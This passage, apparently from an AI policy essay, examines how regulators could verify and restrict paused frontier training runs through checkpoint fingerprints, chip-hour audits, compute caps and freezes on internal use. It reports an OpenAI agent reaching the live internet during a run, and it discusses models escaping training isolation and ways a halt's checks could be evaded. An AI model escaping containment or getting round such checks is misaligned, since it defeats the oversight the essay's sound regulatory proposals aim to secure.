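Checking a halt on one known run is easier. When the halt begins, inspectors could record a fingerprint of the checkpoint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. When training resumes, the developer shows that it is starting from the same file. This proves that the file is unchanged, but someone could still have trained a copy elsewhere.

Inspectors therefore also need to account for how the chips were used. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the company's records leave 5 per cent of those hours unexplained, it could have secretly continued the run for about 17 hours. A regulator might tolerate 17 extra hours near the end of a long pretraining run, but not if it was worried about a short burst of reinforcement learning in hacking.

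Pretraining is relatively hard to hide from someone who can monitor a data centre, because the chips continuously exchange large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning looks more like running a model for customers, since the chips spend much of their time producing model output. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to check whether the model's weights were changing, which requires access to the company's systems. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. Evaluators who already work inside a company could check a halt sooner than a newly appointed inspector.

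### Three ways to restrict a run

| | Full halt | Cap on computation | Frozen internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops | Continues up to a fixed amount | Continues |
| Evaluation | Only in strong isolation | Continues | Continues |
| Staff use | Stops | May continue | Only for testing and safety research |
| What inspectors check | Chips and checkpoint | Total computation used | Access records |
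| Main weakness | Delays the model and may delay testing | Abilities can still grow quickly | Doesn't prevent theft or an escape during training |

A full halt is appropriate when containment fails. IANS quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety argument for the September run had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. When the agent reached it, the company lost part of its reason for believing the run was safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the wider pause began, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

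A regulator could build its test around such documents. The developer would list the assumptions that a run's safety depends on, and a finding that undermined one of them would halt the run unless another safeguard covered the gap. If an evaluator reports that a model can break out of the type of isolated environment it is training in, the regulator should stop the run even if the developer disagrees. A finding about a model's virology skills would rarely meet this test, because those skills don't help the model escape, but such a finding might meet it if the weights were badly protected.

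A cap on further computation suits a finding that is weak or comes early in a run, when the main worry is what the model will become. For example, the regulator could allow 5 per cent more computation than the run had used by the day of the finding. On day 40 of the 100-day run, that means two more days of training, enough to reach a convenient stopping point and produce another checkpoint to test. After that, the cap works like a halt until the panel rules. Computation is easier to measure than ability, but a developer may find ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation.

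Freezing internal use is appropriate when a model might speed up dangerous research or misbehave inside the company's systems, provided the training environment itself is secure. Anthropic has promised a limited version of this: for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short.

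Even so, waiting before each new model may do more than delaying one run by six weeks, because the waits add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They aren't directly comparable with the project's estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay, which concerns dangerous capabilities more generally and a single delay at one company. The effect of repeated waits is still limited, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

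For most disputed findings, the regulator could combine the less disruptive measures by freezing internal use on the day of the finding, capping further computation, and ordering a retest within 14 days. The panel could then order a full halt if the retest or the company's own monitoring showed that containment had failed. Both the cap and the halt should lapse after a fixed time unless the panel gives reasons for renewing them, so that slow testing doesn't become an unofficial ban. If a developer has already stopped voluntarily, the regulator could count those days towards the time limit, much as athletes receive credit for suspensions they accept voluntarily.
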